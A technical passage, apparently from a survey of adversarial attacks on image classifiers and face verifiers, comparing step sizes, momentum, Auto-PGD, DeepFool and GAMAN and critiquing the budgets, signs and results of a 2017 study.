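Comparisons are even harder to interpret when the perturbations differ in size. In *The Role of Sign and Direction of Gradient*, Agarwal (2020) attacked an AlexNet classifier that labelled 63.54% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Accuracy fell to 0.0% when the attack used the sign of the gradient and to 26.39% when it used the gradient without taking its sign. But Agarwal describes the signed noise as perceptible and the unsigned noise as imperceptible, so at least part of the gap could come from the amount of noise.

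### Step length

In GA and GAMAN, γ only scales the gradient g, so each step has length γ·‖g‖, which changes with the gradient. If no entry of g is zero, a signed step changes every pixel value by γ, so its L2 norm is fixed at γ·√n, where n is the number of values.

Step length varies widely when GA runs on the toy recogniser with γ = 1 and no budget. The first step has length 0.046 and the second 0.054. The steps grow as the classifier's confidence in A falls, and the seventh, of length 0.54, takes the image across the boundary to C. The eighth would have length 3.2, more than the total distance covered by the first seven. A larger γ would shorten the slow start but make the later steps even longer, and only the projection would limit them.

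Dividing the gradient by its length before multiplying by γ solves this. Every step then has length γ, and the factor 1 − p(y), which makes the log-loss gradient small when the classifier is confident, cancels out. With normalised steps of length 0.25, GA crosses the toy boundary on the fifth step. Normalisation does not help if the computer has rounded the gradient to zero, because a zero gradient has no direction.

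Later software tends to match the step to the norm that limits the perturbation. Yang and colleagues define their one-step attack on face recognisers as ε times the sign of the gradient for an L∞ budget, and ε times the normalised gradient for an L2 budget. In both cases, the single step uses the whole budget. The function in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.iterative_gradient_method* also switches between these two forms according to the norm. However, it multiplies ε by the width of the pixel range for L∞ but not for L2, so the same ε can give very different step sizes on images with pixel values from 0 to 255.

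*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, 2019) separates direction from size to find a small L2 perturbation quickly. Carlini and Wagner's attack adds a penalty for size to the loss and requires a slow search for the right penalty weight. Rony's attack increases the log-loss and controls the size by projection, so it needs no such search.

### Momentum

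Gradients from successive steps can disagree, particularly when the steps are large. MI-FGSM, which Yang and colleagues include under the name MIM, therefore follows a running total of past gradients. For dodging a face verifier, its update is

m ← μ·m + ∇D / ‖∇D‖₁,

t ← t + γ·sign(m),

followed by projection. Here D is the distance between embeddings, μ sets how much of the old total remains, and ‖∇D‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by this sum gives every gradient the same total weight. Without it, one late gradient could swamp all the earlier ones, as in the toy recogniser, where the log-loss gradient at (1, 1) is about 95 times as long as at the start.

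Suppose the normalised gradient for one pixel value alternates between 0.2 and −0.1. BI alternately raises and lowers the value by γ, with no net change. With μ = 1, MI-FGSM's running total is 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and so on. The total stays positive, so MI-FGSM keeps raising the value. MI-FGSM was originally designed to improve transfer to other recognisers.

### Auto-PGD and other step schedules

Large steps explore more of the permitted region, while small steps are better for the final climb to a maximum, so a fixed step size is a compromise. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss levelled off after a few iterations at almost any fixed step size. Extremely small steps avoided the plateau but gave no better final result. Adding iterations therefore does not necessarily make a fixed-step attack stronger.

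Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of an L∞ budget from one side to the other. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since.

After each halving, the search restarts from the best image it has found. The checkpoints become more frequent as the run goes on. In a 100-iteration run, they fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the step size can shrink from 2ε to ε/128 by the end.

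Like MI-FGSM, Auto-PGD uses momentum, but it averages movements instead of gradients. Each new movement combines 75% of the ordinary projected step with 25% of the previous movement. The tester chooses only the number of iterations, and Auto-PGD uses more of them to explore when the run is longer.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum, at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. On 43 classifiers trained against L∞ perturbations, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 with the log-loss and on 37 with the CW loss. It lowered average robust accuracy by 0.84 percentage points more than the most successful fixed setting, ε/4 with momentum, when both used the log-loss, and by 0.96 points more when both used the CW loss. Changing the loss at a fixed step size lowered average accuracy by more than four points, so the loss mattered more than the schedule on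 these classifiers.

In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that PGD with fixed, signed steps and no momentum often falls into a cycle. If the nearest misclassified image lies just outside the perturbation budget, a step can take the image past the best permitted point, and the next can bring it back. Each step depends only on the current image, so once the attack returns to an image it has already visited, it repeats the same path forever. Stopping then gives exactly the same test result, and it saved over 90% of the iterations on seven of the twelve defended classifiers they tested.

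They also compared a fixed step size of ε/4 with Auto-PGD on seven defended CIFAR classifiers, using the log-loss and 500 iterations. The fixed step gave lower robust accuracy on five of them, by 7 to 11.5 percentage points on four of those five. On the other three classifiers, the two attacks were within about 1.2 points of each other. This suggests a problem specific to those four runs more than a general weakness of Auto-PGD, especially as Croce and Hein found the opposite ranking on most of a larger set, but it is still a good reason to run both attacks.

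Researchers still use both fixed and adaptive step sizes. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, from August 2026, takes 20 steps of ε/4 and calls this consistent with common protocols. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, from September 2026, describes Auto-PGD's halving rule as the remedy for PGD's fixed step size.

The choice of direction and size matters less when an attack takes many steps, because it has more opportunities to recover from a poor step size. *WITCHcraft* (2020) used a random step size for each pixel. Against a defended CIFAR-10 classifier, this reduced robust accuracy from 47.04% to 45.92% with 20 steps, but only from 45.29% to 45.20% with 100 steps.

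However, many steps cannot help if they are all too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which attacks classifiers of network traffic, found ten-step PGD weaker than FGS until the step size reached 0.05. At least part of the reason is that ten signed steps of 0.01 can change a value by at most 0.1, so they cannot use a budget of 0.3, which FGS reaches in one step. This limit applies equally to photographs, although the paper describes its result as specific to normalised tabular data. The paper recommends a step size of ε divided by the number of steps. This is the smallest size that lets a value reach the limit, and the value reaches it only if its gradient never changes sign. Twenty steps of ε/4 could cover five times the budget, which leaves room for reversals.

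Fixed steps can also cause problems when developers train a network on perturbed images. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step perturbations suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks, partly to fixed steps. To address this, the earlier work varies the step size with the loss.

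### The step sizes of the 2017 study

Oh and colleagues used γ = 10,000 for GA and BI and γ = 5,000 for GAMAN, with K = 100 iterations. In GA and GAMAN, γ can be much larger than the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, because it multiplies gradients whose entries can be tiny. GA reaches a perturbation norm of 1000 in 100 steps if the gradient has an average length of 0.001 and its direction stays the same. If the direction varies, the average length has to be greater.

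GA's multiplier is twice GAMAN's, but its log-loss gradient also contains the factor 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the probability the recogniser gives the true person. GAMAN's gradient lacks this factor. If the two gradients are otherwise similar in length, GA takes shorter steps than GAMAN when p(y) is above 0.5. Its steps are a fiftieth as long when p(y) is 0.99, and about twice as long when p(y) is close to zero. GAMAN can therefore use up its budget sooner on photographs that the recogniser identifies confidently.

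Oh and colleagues chose K so that the norm would reach 1000 for most test photographs, which means some perturbations stayed smaller. In their supplement, they vary ε from 100 to 2000 without changing γ or K. A step of length 200 is a tenth of the largest budget and twice the smallest, so the methods behave differently at the two ends of that range. The supplement partly addresses this by plotting the average norm the perturbations reached.

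BI's stated multiplier, γ = 10,000, is hard to take literally. A signed step with this multiplier would change every pixel value by 10,000 levels. Projection would then shrink the change to about 2.6 levels per value, and the next step would overwrite it almost completely, so BI would keep only the signs of its latest gradient. It would also reach the full budget on the first iteration, so there would be no need to choose K to give it time to do so. The code may rescale the signed gradient before applying γ, but the paper does not mention this.

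### What a budget of 1000 means

The 2017 paper's description of its budget, 2% of pixels changed by 1/256, is also puzzling because it does not match an L2 norm of 1000. It would fit a squared norm of 1000, which would make the perturbation about 32 times smaller.

The norms that Oh and colleagues print below their example images help to decide between them. The last two columns give the root-mean-square change per value, in levels, for an image of the network's input size:

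| Example | Printed number | If it is a norm | If it is a squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA and GAMAN, main setting | 1000 | 2.6 | 0.08 |
| GAMAN, larger budget | 2000 | 5.2 | 0.12 |
| Blurred photographs | 1865 to 7957 | 4.8 to 20.5 | 0.11 to 0.23 |

Oh and colleagues note small visible artefacts at 2000 and treat the blurring as plainly visible. Neither would be visible if the average change were a fraction of one level. The printed numbers must therefore be ordinary norms, and the 2% figure is almost certainly a mistake. The budget allows perturbations far larger than that figure suggests, though still hard to see.

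### The minus sign in the updates

Oh and colleagues say that GA increases the loss, but they print its update as t − γ∇L, which would decrease it. Decreasing the loss would raise the recogniser's confidence in the correct identity. They show this effect elsewhere in the paper, using perturbations designed to disrupt GoogLeNet while helping AlexNet. They reversed the sign of the loss for AlexNet, and its recognition rate rose from 83.8% to 97.9%. In the main experiments, recognition rates fell to almost zero, so the updates must have increased the loss, and a replication should use a plus sign.

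The README for Oh and colleagues' code explains how to install and run the scripts but does not define ε or γ or give the update rule. Anyone who runs the code can check all three by printing the loss and the norm of t after each iteration. The loss should generally rise, and the norm should level off near 1000, or near 32 if the code limits the squared norm. If BI's norm reaches its limit in the first iteration, the multiplier of 10,000 may well apply directly to the signs.

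## Choosing when to stop

Once the recogniser's answer is wrong, a method can stop there or keep changing the photograph to make the error harder to undo. The choice depends on which of two problems the tester wants to solve. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

minimise ‖t‖ over t, subject to a wrong answer for x + t.

BI, GA and GAMAN look for the highest loss within the budget ε.

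Solving the first problem gives a distance for each photograph, while solving the second gives a perturbation within the permitted size that may or may not cause an error.

### How DeepFool reaches the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with a classifier whose scores are linear functions of the pixels. The images for which a wrong identity c ties with the true identity y then form a flat surface, and the shortest way to that surface runs along the gradient of the score difference. The step that lands exactly on it is

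step = (s(y) − s(c)) / ‖∇s(c) − ∇s(y)‖² · (∇s(c) − ∇s(y)).

The gradient's length is squared in the denominator because dividing by it once turns the gap between the scores into a distance, and dividing by it again gives the gradient a length of one. The tester therefore does not need to choose a step size γ.

A deep network's scores are not linear, so DeepFool estimates the boundaries afresh at each new image and repeats the calculation:

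1. Compute the scores and their gradients at x + t.
2. Take the wrong identity c whose estimated boundary is nearest.
3. Add the step above to t.
4. If the recogniser still names the true person, return to the first line.
5. Multiply the final t by 1 + η.

The last line adds a small overshoot. Without it, the steps can converge on the boundary, where the two scores tie, and never cross it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an overshoot of η = 0.02.

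In the toy recogniser, C trails A by 5 and the gradient of the difference is (3, 4), whose squared length is 25. The step is 5/25 · (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and brings both scores to 5.4. The overshoot lengthens the perturbation to (0.612, 0.816) and puts C ahead by 0.1. One step is enough because the toy scores are exactly linear.

For a classifier with two classes, the procedure is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The steps get smaller as the gap between the scores closes. On the image classifiers that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, it usually took fewer than three steps. The procedure may not find the smallest perturbation, because each step moves toward the boundary nearest to where the previous step ended.

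Software versions add some limits. The DeepFool function described in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lets the user set a maximum number of iterations, a rule to prevent vanishing steps, and the number of classes to consider. Considering fewer classes saves a lot of computation on a recogniser with hundreds of identities, but DeepFool may then miss the nearest decision boundary.

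DeepFool also has an L∞ version. It chooses the identity and sets the step size by dividing the gap by the sum of the absolute gradient entries, then moves along the gradient's sign. In the toy recogniser, this gives a perturbation of 5/7 · (1, 1), or about (0.71, 0.71). The largest single change is 0.71 instead of 0.8, while the L2 norm rises slightly, to 1.01.

### DeepFool on a face verifier

A face verifier has only one boundary, the match threshold δ, so DeepFool has no identity to choose. The two-answer version of the method applies directly, with D − δ as the function that has to change sign. D is again the squared distance between the embeddings of the perturbed photograph and the reference. The step becomes

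step = (δ − D) / ‖∇D‖² · ∇D.

For dodging, D starts below δ, so the fraction is positive and the step increases D. For impersonation, D starts above δ and the same formula decreases it.

The choice of reference photograph matters even more for DeepFool than for GA. DeepFool divides by the squared length of the gradient, so a short gradient produces a long step, whereas in GA it produces a short one. When the reference is a near-duplicate, the gradient is so short that DeepFool can overshoot by a wide margin.

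Suppose the angle between the embeddings grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation. ArcFace's threshold of 1.432 corresponds to an angle of 73.5°. If the two photographs start 40° apart, the embedding has to turn only 33.5° to reach the threshold, but DeepFool's first step turns it 43°. If they start 10° apart, the first step is about 3.6 times as long as it needs to be. In both cases the first step crosses the threshold, so DeepFool stops and returns a perturbation larger than necessary.

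Replacing D and δ with the angle and its threshold removes the error in this simplified case, because the angle is linear in the size of the perturbation. On a real network, a tester can also shrink the finished perturbation step by step to find the smallest multiple that still changes the decision.

### GAMAN's run past the boundary

DeepFool cannot simply continue after an error, because its step length depends on a gap that is close to zero at the boundary. GAMAN avoids this by using a fixed multiplier, γ. Oh and colleagues reasoned that continuing would move the photograph further into the region the recogniser assigns to the wrong identity, where later processing is less likely to undo the error.

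The table shows GAMAN running on the toy recogniser with γ = 0.2 and an L2 budget of 2. The lead is the highest score for a wrong identity minus A's score.

| Step | Perturbation | A | B | C | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −4.0 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0) | 5.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 | −3.8 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0) | 5.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | −3.6 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0) | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | −3.2 |
| 4 | (1.2, 0.8) | 4.8 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
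| 5 | (1.50, 1.33) | 4.5 | 2.0 | 9.3 | 4.8 |

GAMAN's first three steps target B. C then becomes the runner-up, and the fourth step crosses the boundary. The perturbation's norm is then 1.44, compared with 1.02 for DeepFool's finished perturbation. The fifth step would take the perturbation to (1.8, 1.6), which exceeds the budget, so projection shortens it to length 2.

Shrinking both finished perturbations by 10% shows the benefit of continuing. DeepFool's perturbation becomes (0.55, 0.73), which puts A back in the lead by 0.4, so the classifier gives the right answer. GAMAN's still leaves C ahead by 3.8, and it would keep fooling the classifier until it had shrunk by nearly half.

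Part of GAMAN's advantage comes from the larger size of its perturbation. Stretching DeepFool's perturbation to length 2 gives (1.2, 1.6), which puts C ahead by 5.0, slightly more than GAMAN does. In the toy recogniser, DeepFool's direction is the best possible, and its only weakness is stopping early. In a deep network the best direction changes with distance, so a stretched perturbation may do worse than one computed at full size. Testing a stretched perturbation would still help separate the effect of direction from that of size, with little extra work.

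A tester can also stop between these two points. The cap κ in the Carlini–Wagner loss sets the lead that the wrong identity must reach. In the toy recogniser, a lead of κ requires a perturbation norm of at least (5 + κ)/5, so κ = 0 gives DeepFool's result and κ = 5 uses the whole budget of 2. For a verifier, the tester can similarly aim for a distance somewhat beyond δ.

### The size of DeepFool's perturbations in 2017

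Oh and colleagues gave DeepFool the same L2 limit of 1000 as the other methods, but its perturbations stayed well below that limit. In their supplement, they report norms of 100 or less for DeepFool and attribute this to early stopping. The norms printed under their twelve example photographs range from 0 to 185, with a median of 82. Five exceed 100, so the reported range probably describes the averages in their plot.

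In a 224 × 224 colour image, a norm of 100 is a root-mean-square change of only 0.26 levels per colour value. Image files store whole levels, so saving an image rounds its values. After rounding and resizing, GoogLeNet again identified the person in 51.8% of the photographs perturbed with DeepFool, compared with 4.0% of those perturbed with GAMAN.

Two of the twelve norms are zero, probably because GoogLeNet misidentified those photographs without any perturbation, as it did about 12% of the test photographs. DeepFool leaves such photographs unchanged, whereas GAMAN perturbed both up to the limit.

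The main 2017 comparison therefore uses perturbations of very different sizes, even though all stay within the same budget. Oh and colleagues report that GAMAN also did best at the other budgets they tried, but a direct comparison would require rescaling DeepFool's perturbations to match GAMAN's norm on each photograph.

### Measuring the distance to an error

Early stopping suits a tester who wants to know how close a recogniser is to making a mistake. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a classifier's robustness as the average of ‖t‖/‖x‖, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's label, relative to the size of the image. With DeepFool, they estimated this at 0.0019 for GoogLeNet on everyday photographs from ImageNet. FGS gave 0.047, about 25 times as much.

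That gap makes FGS's direction look worse than it is. The comparison used a single ε for FGS, large enough to get 90% of the images misclassified, so most images were perturbed more than necessary. It also measured perturbation size in the L2 norm, which does not suit signed steps. When both methods were measured in the L∞ norm on four smaller networks, FGS needed perturbations 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's, compared with 3.5 to 5.2 times in the L2 norm.

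A method designed for a fixed budget can also find the smallest budget at which it succeeds, if the tester runs it at different budgets. Yang and colleagues do this for face verifiers. For each pair of photographs, they raise the budget, ε, until the attack succeeds, then halve the remaining interval ten times, which narrows it to about a thousandth of its width. Their step size is 1.5ε divided by the number of steps, so it changes with the budget.

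The search assumes that an attack which succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. This holds if the attack finds the true maximum of the loss, since a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, but a method can fail to find it. One-step methods are the most likely to violate the assumption. On some datasets, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not fool the classifier on every image with FGS, however large they made ε.

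The minimum distances also give the success rate at every budget without further attacks. If three photographs need norms of 40, 80 and 150, a budget of 100 succeeds on two of them. Plotting the success rate against the budget ε gives a distance-to-error curve, which is more useful than a single rate because which of two recognisers is fooled more often can depend on the budget.

Yang and colleagues report these median minimum perturbations, among others, as root-mean-square changes in levels. Their Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack is a version adapted for embeddings.

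| Network | One step, dodging | BI, dodging | MI-FGSM, dodging | CW, dodging | CW, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| ArcFace | 1.09 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| MobileFace | 1.11 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| ResNet50 | 1.53 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

The choice of attack affects how networks rank for robustness, as well as their individual scores. ResNet50 looks 40% more robust than ArcFace under the one-step attack, but the two look equally robust under CW. CW found the smallest median perturbation on all 15 ordinarily trained networks, although it had 100 steps while BI and MI-FGSM had 20. MI-FGSM needed a larger median perturbation than BI on all 15, so momentum did not help to find small perturbations here.

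Under the CW attack, impersonation took a smaller perturbation than dodging on all of the 15 networks except FaceNet, although Yang and colleagues remark that impersonation is generally harder. One likely reason is that embeddings of unrelated faces tend to be roughly at right angles, which corresponds to a distance D of 2, and most of the thresholds lie between 1.3 and 1.7. An impersonator who can use the network's gradients may therefore have less distance to cover than someone dodging a match with a good photograph of themselves.

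All of these medians are larger than the median of the twelve DeepFool examples from 2017, which is equivalent to 0.21 levels. The CW values for dodging range from 0.54 to 0.85. The two studies used different tasks, images and attacks, so the difference does not show that face verifiers are harder to disturb than the 2017 classifiers. In both settings, a change of less than one level per value is enough when the attacker has the gradients and no one rounds the pixels.

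Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also argue for small perturbations in training. Further training on DeepFool's images changed the test error of one CIFAR-10 network only slightly, from 11.5% to 11.2%, while FGS images raised it to 21.2%. Robustness also fell when they doubled or tripled DeepFool's perturbations. But they trained for only five extra passes over the data, and later work has succeeded with fixed perturbation budgets. Yang and colleagues trained face networks on PGD perturbations of up to 8 levels, and the median CW distance for dodging rose to 2.06, though accuracy on unperturbed faces was only 91.3%.

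### How close DeepFool comes to the minimum

The smallest perturbation should end on the decision boundary and meet it at a right angle. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, checked both properties on CIFAR-10 networks. Most of DeepFool's perturbations still worked when shortened to about 90% of their length, so the method often overshot the boundary. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its end, which should be 1 if the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, was 0.89 on a small network but 0.14 on a ResNet-18.

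Their successor, SuperDeepFool, adds a correction. It runs DeepFool until the answer is wrong, computes the gradient w of the score difference at that point, and replaces the perturbation t with its projection onto w:

t ← (t·w / ‖w‖²) · w.

If the recogniser identifies the true person again, the method repeats the two stages. In the toy recogniser, GAMAN with very small steps detours through B and reaches the boundary at (0.92, 0.56), with a norm of 1.08. Since w is (3, 4) there, the projection is 5/25 · (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8), the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary.

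On an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the median L2 norm of the perturbations was 0.31 with DeepFool and 0.09 with SuperDeepFool, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. SuperDeepFool needed 37 gradient computations, compared with 23 for DeepFool. Shortening DeepFool's perturbations by a tenth could not produce this difference in size, so most of their excess length must come from their direction. On the 0–255 scale, the medians are about 79 and 23. DeepFool's 79 is close to the median of 82 in the 2017 examples, which suggests that those perturbations, though small, may also have been several times larger than necessary.

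DeepFool did worse still on a defended classifier of handwritten digits. It fooled the classifier on 93.4% of images, with a median perturbation norm of 5.31, while SuperDeepFool succeeded on all of them with a median of 1.37. SuperDeepFool is Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' own method, but other attacks they tested also found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool. The best of these, ALMA, had a median of 1.26 but needed 1,000 gradient computations, compared with 52 for SuperDeepFool.

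A method that searches for the smallest successful perturbation can also be used in a fixed-budget test, since any successful perturbation smaller than ε counts. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced the targeted attack in AutoAttack with SuperDeepFool and tested the new version on six defended CIFAR-10 networks. It used 23% to 65% fewer gradient computations than the original. Robust accuracy was the same or lower on five networks and 0.8 percentage points higher on the sixth.

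Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. They plotted robust accuracy against ε for each attack and measured the area under the curve, which is smaller for an attack that finds smaller perturbations. The score is

(ρ·ε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρ·ε₀ − area for the best result),

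where ρ is the accuracy without perturbations. The best result takes, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any attack found, and ε₀ is the budget at which it fools the network on every image. An attack that always matches the best result scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%.

On five CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool scored 40.6% in one software library and 32.3% in another under the L2 norm, and 46.8% under L∞. These were among the five worst results for each norm. The low scores come from the size of its perturbations, since the better L2 version fooled the networks on 98.6% of images. Under L∞ it scored below one-step FGS (62.9%). This reverses the 2015 comparison, probably because Cinà and colleagues ran FGS with a search for the smallest successful ε on each image. Four of the five networks also had defences, which may make DeepFool's linear estimates less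 accurate.

Rony's minimal-perturbation method and Auto-PGD, a fixed-budget attack run with a search over ε, tied for the highest L2 score, 92.9%. (Rony also co-wrote the benchmark.) BI with the same kind of search scored 94.6% under L∞, close to Auto-PGD's 97.5%. A tester can therefore measure distances well without a dedicated minimal-perturbation method. DeepFool's remaining advantage is speed, as it took 21 seconds and Rony's method took 278.

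An attack's score also depends on its implementation. Auto-PGD's L∞ score fell from 97.5% to 77.5% in one library. Many implementations return the last image of a run, which may not be the best one, so Cinà and colleagues recorded the smallest successful perturbation from any point in the run. No attack reached 100%, and every successful perturbation is at least as large as the true minimum needed to cause an error. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each photograph therefore brings the estimate closer to that minimum.

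## Testing on the recogniser whose gradients were used

A white-box test is the easiest for a perturbation to pass, so a method that does badly on it is unlikely to do better on a different recogniser.

### The 2017 results on four networks

Oh and colleagues ran all six methods on their 4,820 head crops with an L2 limit of 1000. The table gives the recognition rates in per cent.

| Network | No perturbation | FGS | FGV | BI | GA | DeepFool | GAMAN |
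|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 83.8 | 23.6 | 13.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VGG | 86.1 | 16.0 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 87.8 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 91.1 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Three common ways of obscuring a face had little effect at the same norm. Random noise and blur lowered the recognisers' accuracy by at most about two percentage points, and a grey bar across the eyes lowered it by at most about four. These figures are upper limits because even slight blurring or a thin bar exceeds a norm of 1000, so Oh and colleagues tested somewhat larger changes and assumed that smaller ones would have no more effect.

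Random noise has so little effect because it has almost no component along the gradient. In an image with n pixel values, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√n. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, which gives a cosine of about 1/388. To a first approximation, noise therefore changes the loss about 1/388 as much as a perturbation of the same norm along the gradient.

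Oh and colleagues describe AlexNet, the oldest of the four networks, as surprisingly robust. After FGS it still identified 23.6% of the crops, compared with 5.9% for GoogLeNet, which is more accurate on unperturbed photographs. But ResNet-152, the newest network, still identified 20.2% under FGS and did better than AlexNet under FGV. In the one-step variants with other losses, AlexNet did better than ResNet-152 under the score loss but worse under the score difference. These rates depend heavily on how well one particular step suits each network, so they are weak evidence that the photographs lie further from a decision boundary in AlexNet than in the other networks.

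### Why a table of zeros cannot rank the methods

Thirteen of the 16 results for the many-step methods are 0.0%. Since the rates are rounded to one decimal place, the network identified at most two of the 4,820 crops in each of these cases. On AlexNet, BI's 1.2% is about 58 crops and GA's 0.2% is about ten, which is some evidence that GA is more effective than BI on that network. The table shows no difference between GA, DeepFool and GAMAN on the other three networks.

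A recognition rate also doesn't measure how wrong the answer is or how large a perturbation caused it. DeepFool and GAMAN both reduce the rate to zero, although DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary and GAMAN uses a much larger perturbation to go well beyond it.

Later face experiments have the same problem, but with scores near 100% instead of near 0%, because they report attack success rates instead of recognition rates. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) lists 12 dodging attacks on FaceNet. FGS succeeded on 94.6% of images, BI on 99.3%, and the other ten attacks on 100%. FaceNet was apparently the white-box network, since no attack exceeded 78% on the other nine networks. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) reports 100% success throughout against the network that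 supplied the gradients.

A budget sweep in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* shows how much a success rate near its limit can obscure the difference between two methods. The sweep compares two ways of preparing the same MI-FGSM photographs for recognisers that had not supplied the gradients. Dodging success differed by 2.7 percentage points at a budget of 8/255, 22.2 at 16/255 and 5.2 at 32/255, while the difference in cosine similarity, which was not near a limit, stayed between 0.028 and 0.037. A white-box tester can avoid the problem by also reporting the average lead of the wrong identity or the average similarity.

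### The budget sweep

Oh and colleagues also compared the methods on GoogLeNet at perturbation norms of 100, 200, 500, 1000 and 2000. At the same norm, BI and GA disrupted recognition more than FGS and FGV, and GAMAN disrupted it most. At 1000, the recognition rate was 4.0% with GAMAN, 8.3% with BI and 8.6% with GA. At 2000, GAMAN reduced it to nearly zero. Noise, blur and eye bars needed norms 10 to 100 times as large for the same effect.

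However, Oh and colleagues measured every rate after basic processing, which resizes the perturbed image to its original size and rounds its pixel values, so this was not a pure white-box test. A high recognition rate at a budget of 100 could mean that the perturbation was too weak to fool the network or that it did not survive the rounding.

DeepFool's results suggest that the rounding is responsible. Its average norm was 100 or less, yet it still reduced all four networks to 0.0% on unprocessed images. GA and GAMAN might also come close to zero at a budget of 100 if the images were left unprocessed. Ranking the methods by white-box strength alone would require testing budgets well below 100. The published sweep ranks them by a mixture of strength and durability, which is more useful to the owner of a photograph than to someone measuring a network's robustness.

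### Fifteen face verifiers

Yang and colleagues avoided the zeros by measuring the smallest budget at which each attack succeeds. They used the 6,000 face pairs of Labeled Faces in the Wild, testing dodging on the 3,000 that show the same person and impersonation on the 3,000 that show different people. Software detected, aligned and cropped the faces first, so each attack perturbed the crop directly.

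For each attack, the table gives the lowest and highest median among the 15 ordinarily trained networks, in levels on the 0–255 scale. The L2 figures are root-mean-square changes, and the L∞ figures are the largest change to any value. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack was run only under L2.

| Attack | L2, dodging | L2, impersonation | L∞, dodging | L∞, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGS) | 0.73–1.53 | 0.53–1.17 | 1.31–2.64 | 0.97–2.14 |
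| BI | 0.58–0.91 | 0.41–0.73 | 1.06–1.78 | 0.77–1.41 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.62–0.98 | 0.44–0.81 | 1.12–1.91 | 0.80–1.50 |
| CW | 0.54–0.85 | 0.39–0.71 | – | – |

The highest median in the table is 2.64 levels, so on every network a single step that changes no pixel value by more than three levels succeeds on at least half of the pairs. White-box success rates will be close to 100% on any network at the budgets of 8 or 16 levels common in face experiments.

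A modest difference in efficiency between one-step and many-step methods can produce a large difference in success rate at a fixed budget. In the 2017 table, FGS leaves ResNet-152 at 20.2% and BI leaves it at zero. For dodging under L∞, however, the one-step method's median budget was only 1.2 to 1.7 times BI's, depending on the network.

### Architecture, training loss and accuracy

Yang and colleagues conclude that a network's architecture matters more for robustness than the loss used to train it. Most of the losses in their comparison are margin losses, which require a training face to match its own identity by more than a bare win. The CosFace network's loss, LMCL (large margin cosine loss), is

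−log [ exp(s·(cos θ(y) − m)) / (exp(s·(cos θ(y) − m)) + Σ exp(s·cos θ(k))) ],

where θ(k) is the angle between the embedding and a learned vector for identity k, the sum covers the wrong identities, s is a scale and m the margin. ArcFace's loss adds the margin to the angle instead, with cos(θ(y) + m). With m = 0, both reduce to a log-loss on scaled cosines.

Yang and colleagues trained seven architectures with LMCL, and trained one of these, IResNet50, with five losses. These two groups of networks allow a fairly direct comparison. The medians below are again in levels.

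| Group | BI, L∞, dodging | BI, L∞, impersonation | CW, L2, dodging | CW, L2, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven architectures, one loss | 1.17–1.78 | 0.77–1.09 | 0.59–0.85 | 0.39–0.55 |
| One architecture, five losses | 1.41–1.78 | 0.92–1.41 | 0.70–0.85 | 0.49–0.71 |

The finding that robustness depends more on architecture than on loss holds for dodging but not for impersonation. For dodging, the most robust architecture needed a BI perturbation 52% larger than the least robust, while the choice of loss made a difference of at most 26%. For impersonation, the differences under BI were 42% for architecture and 53% for loss, and under CW they were nearly equal.

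Match thresholds may explain part of this. A higher threshold δ makes dodging harder and impersonation easier. Thresholds range from 1.55 to 1.68 for the seven LMCL networks and from 1.08 to 1.55 for the five IResNet50 networks.

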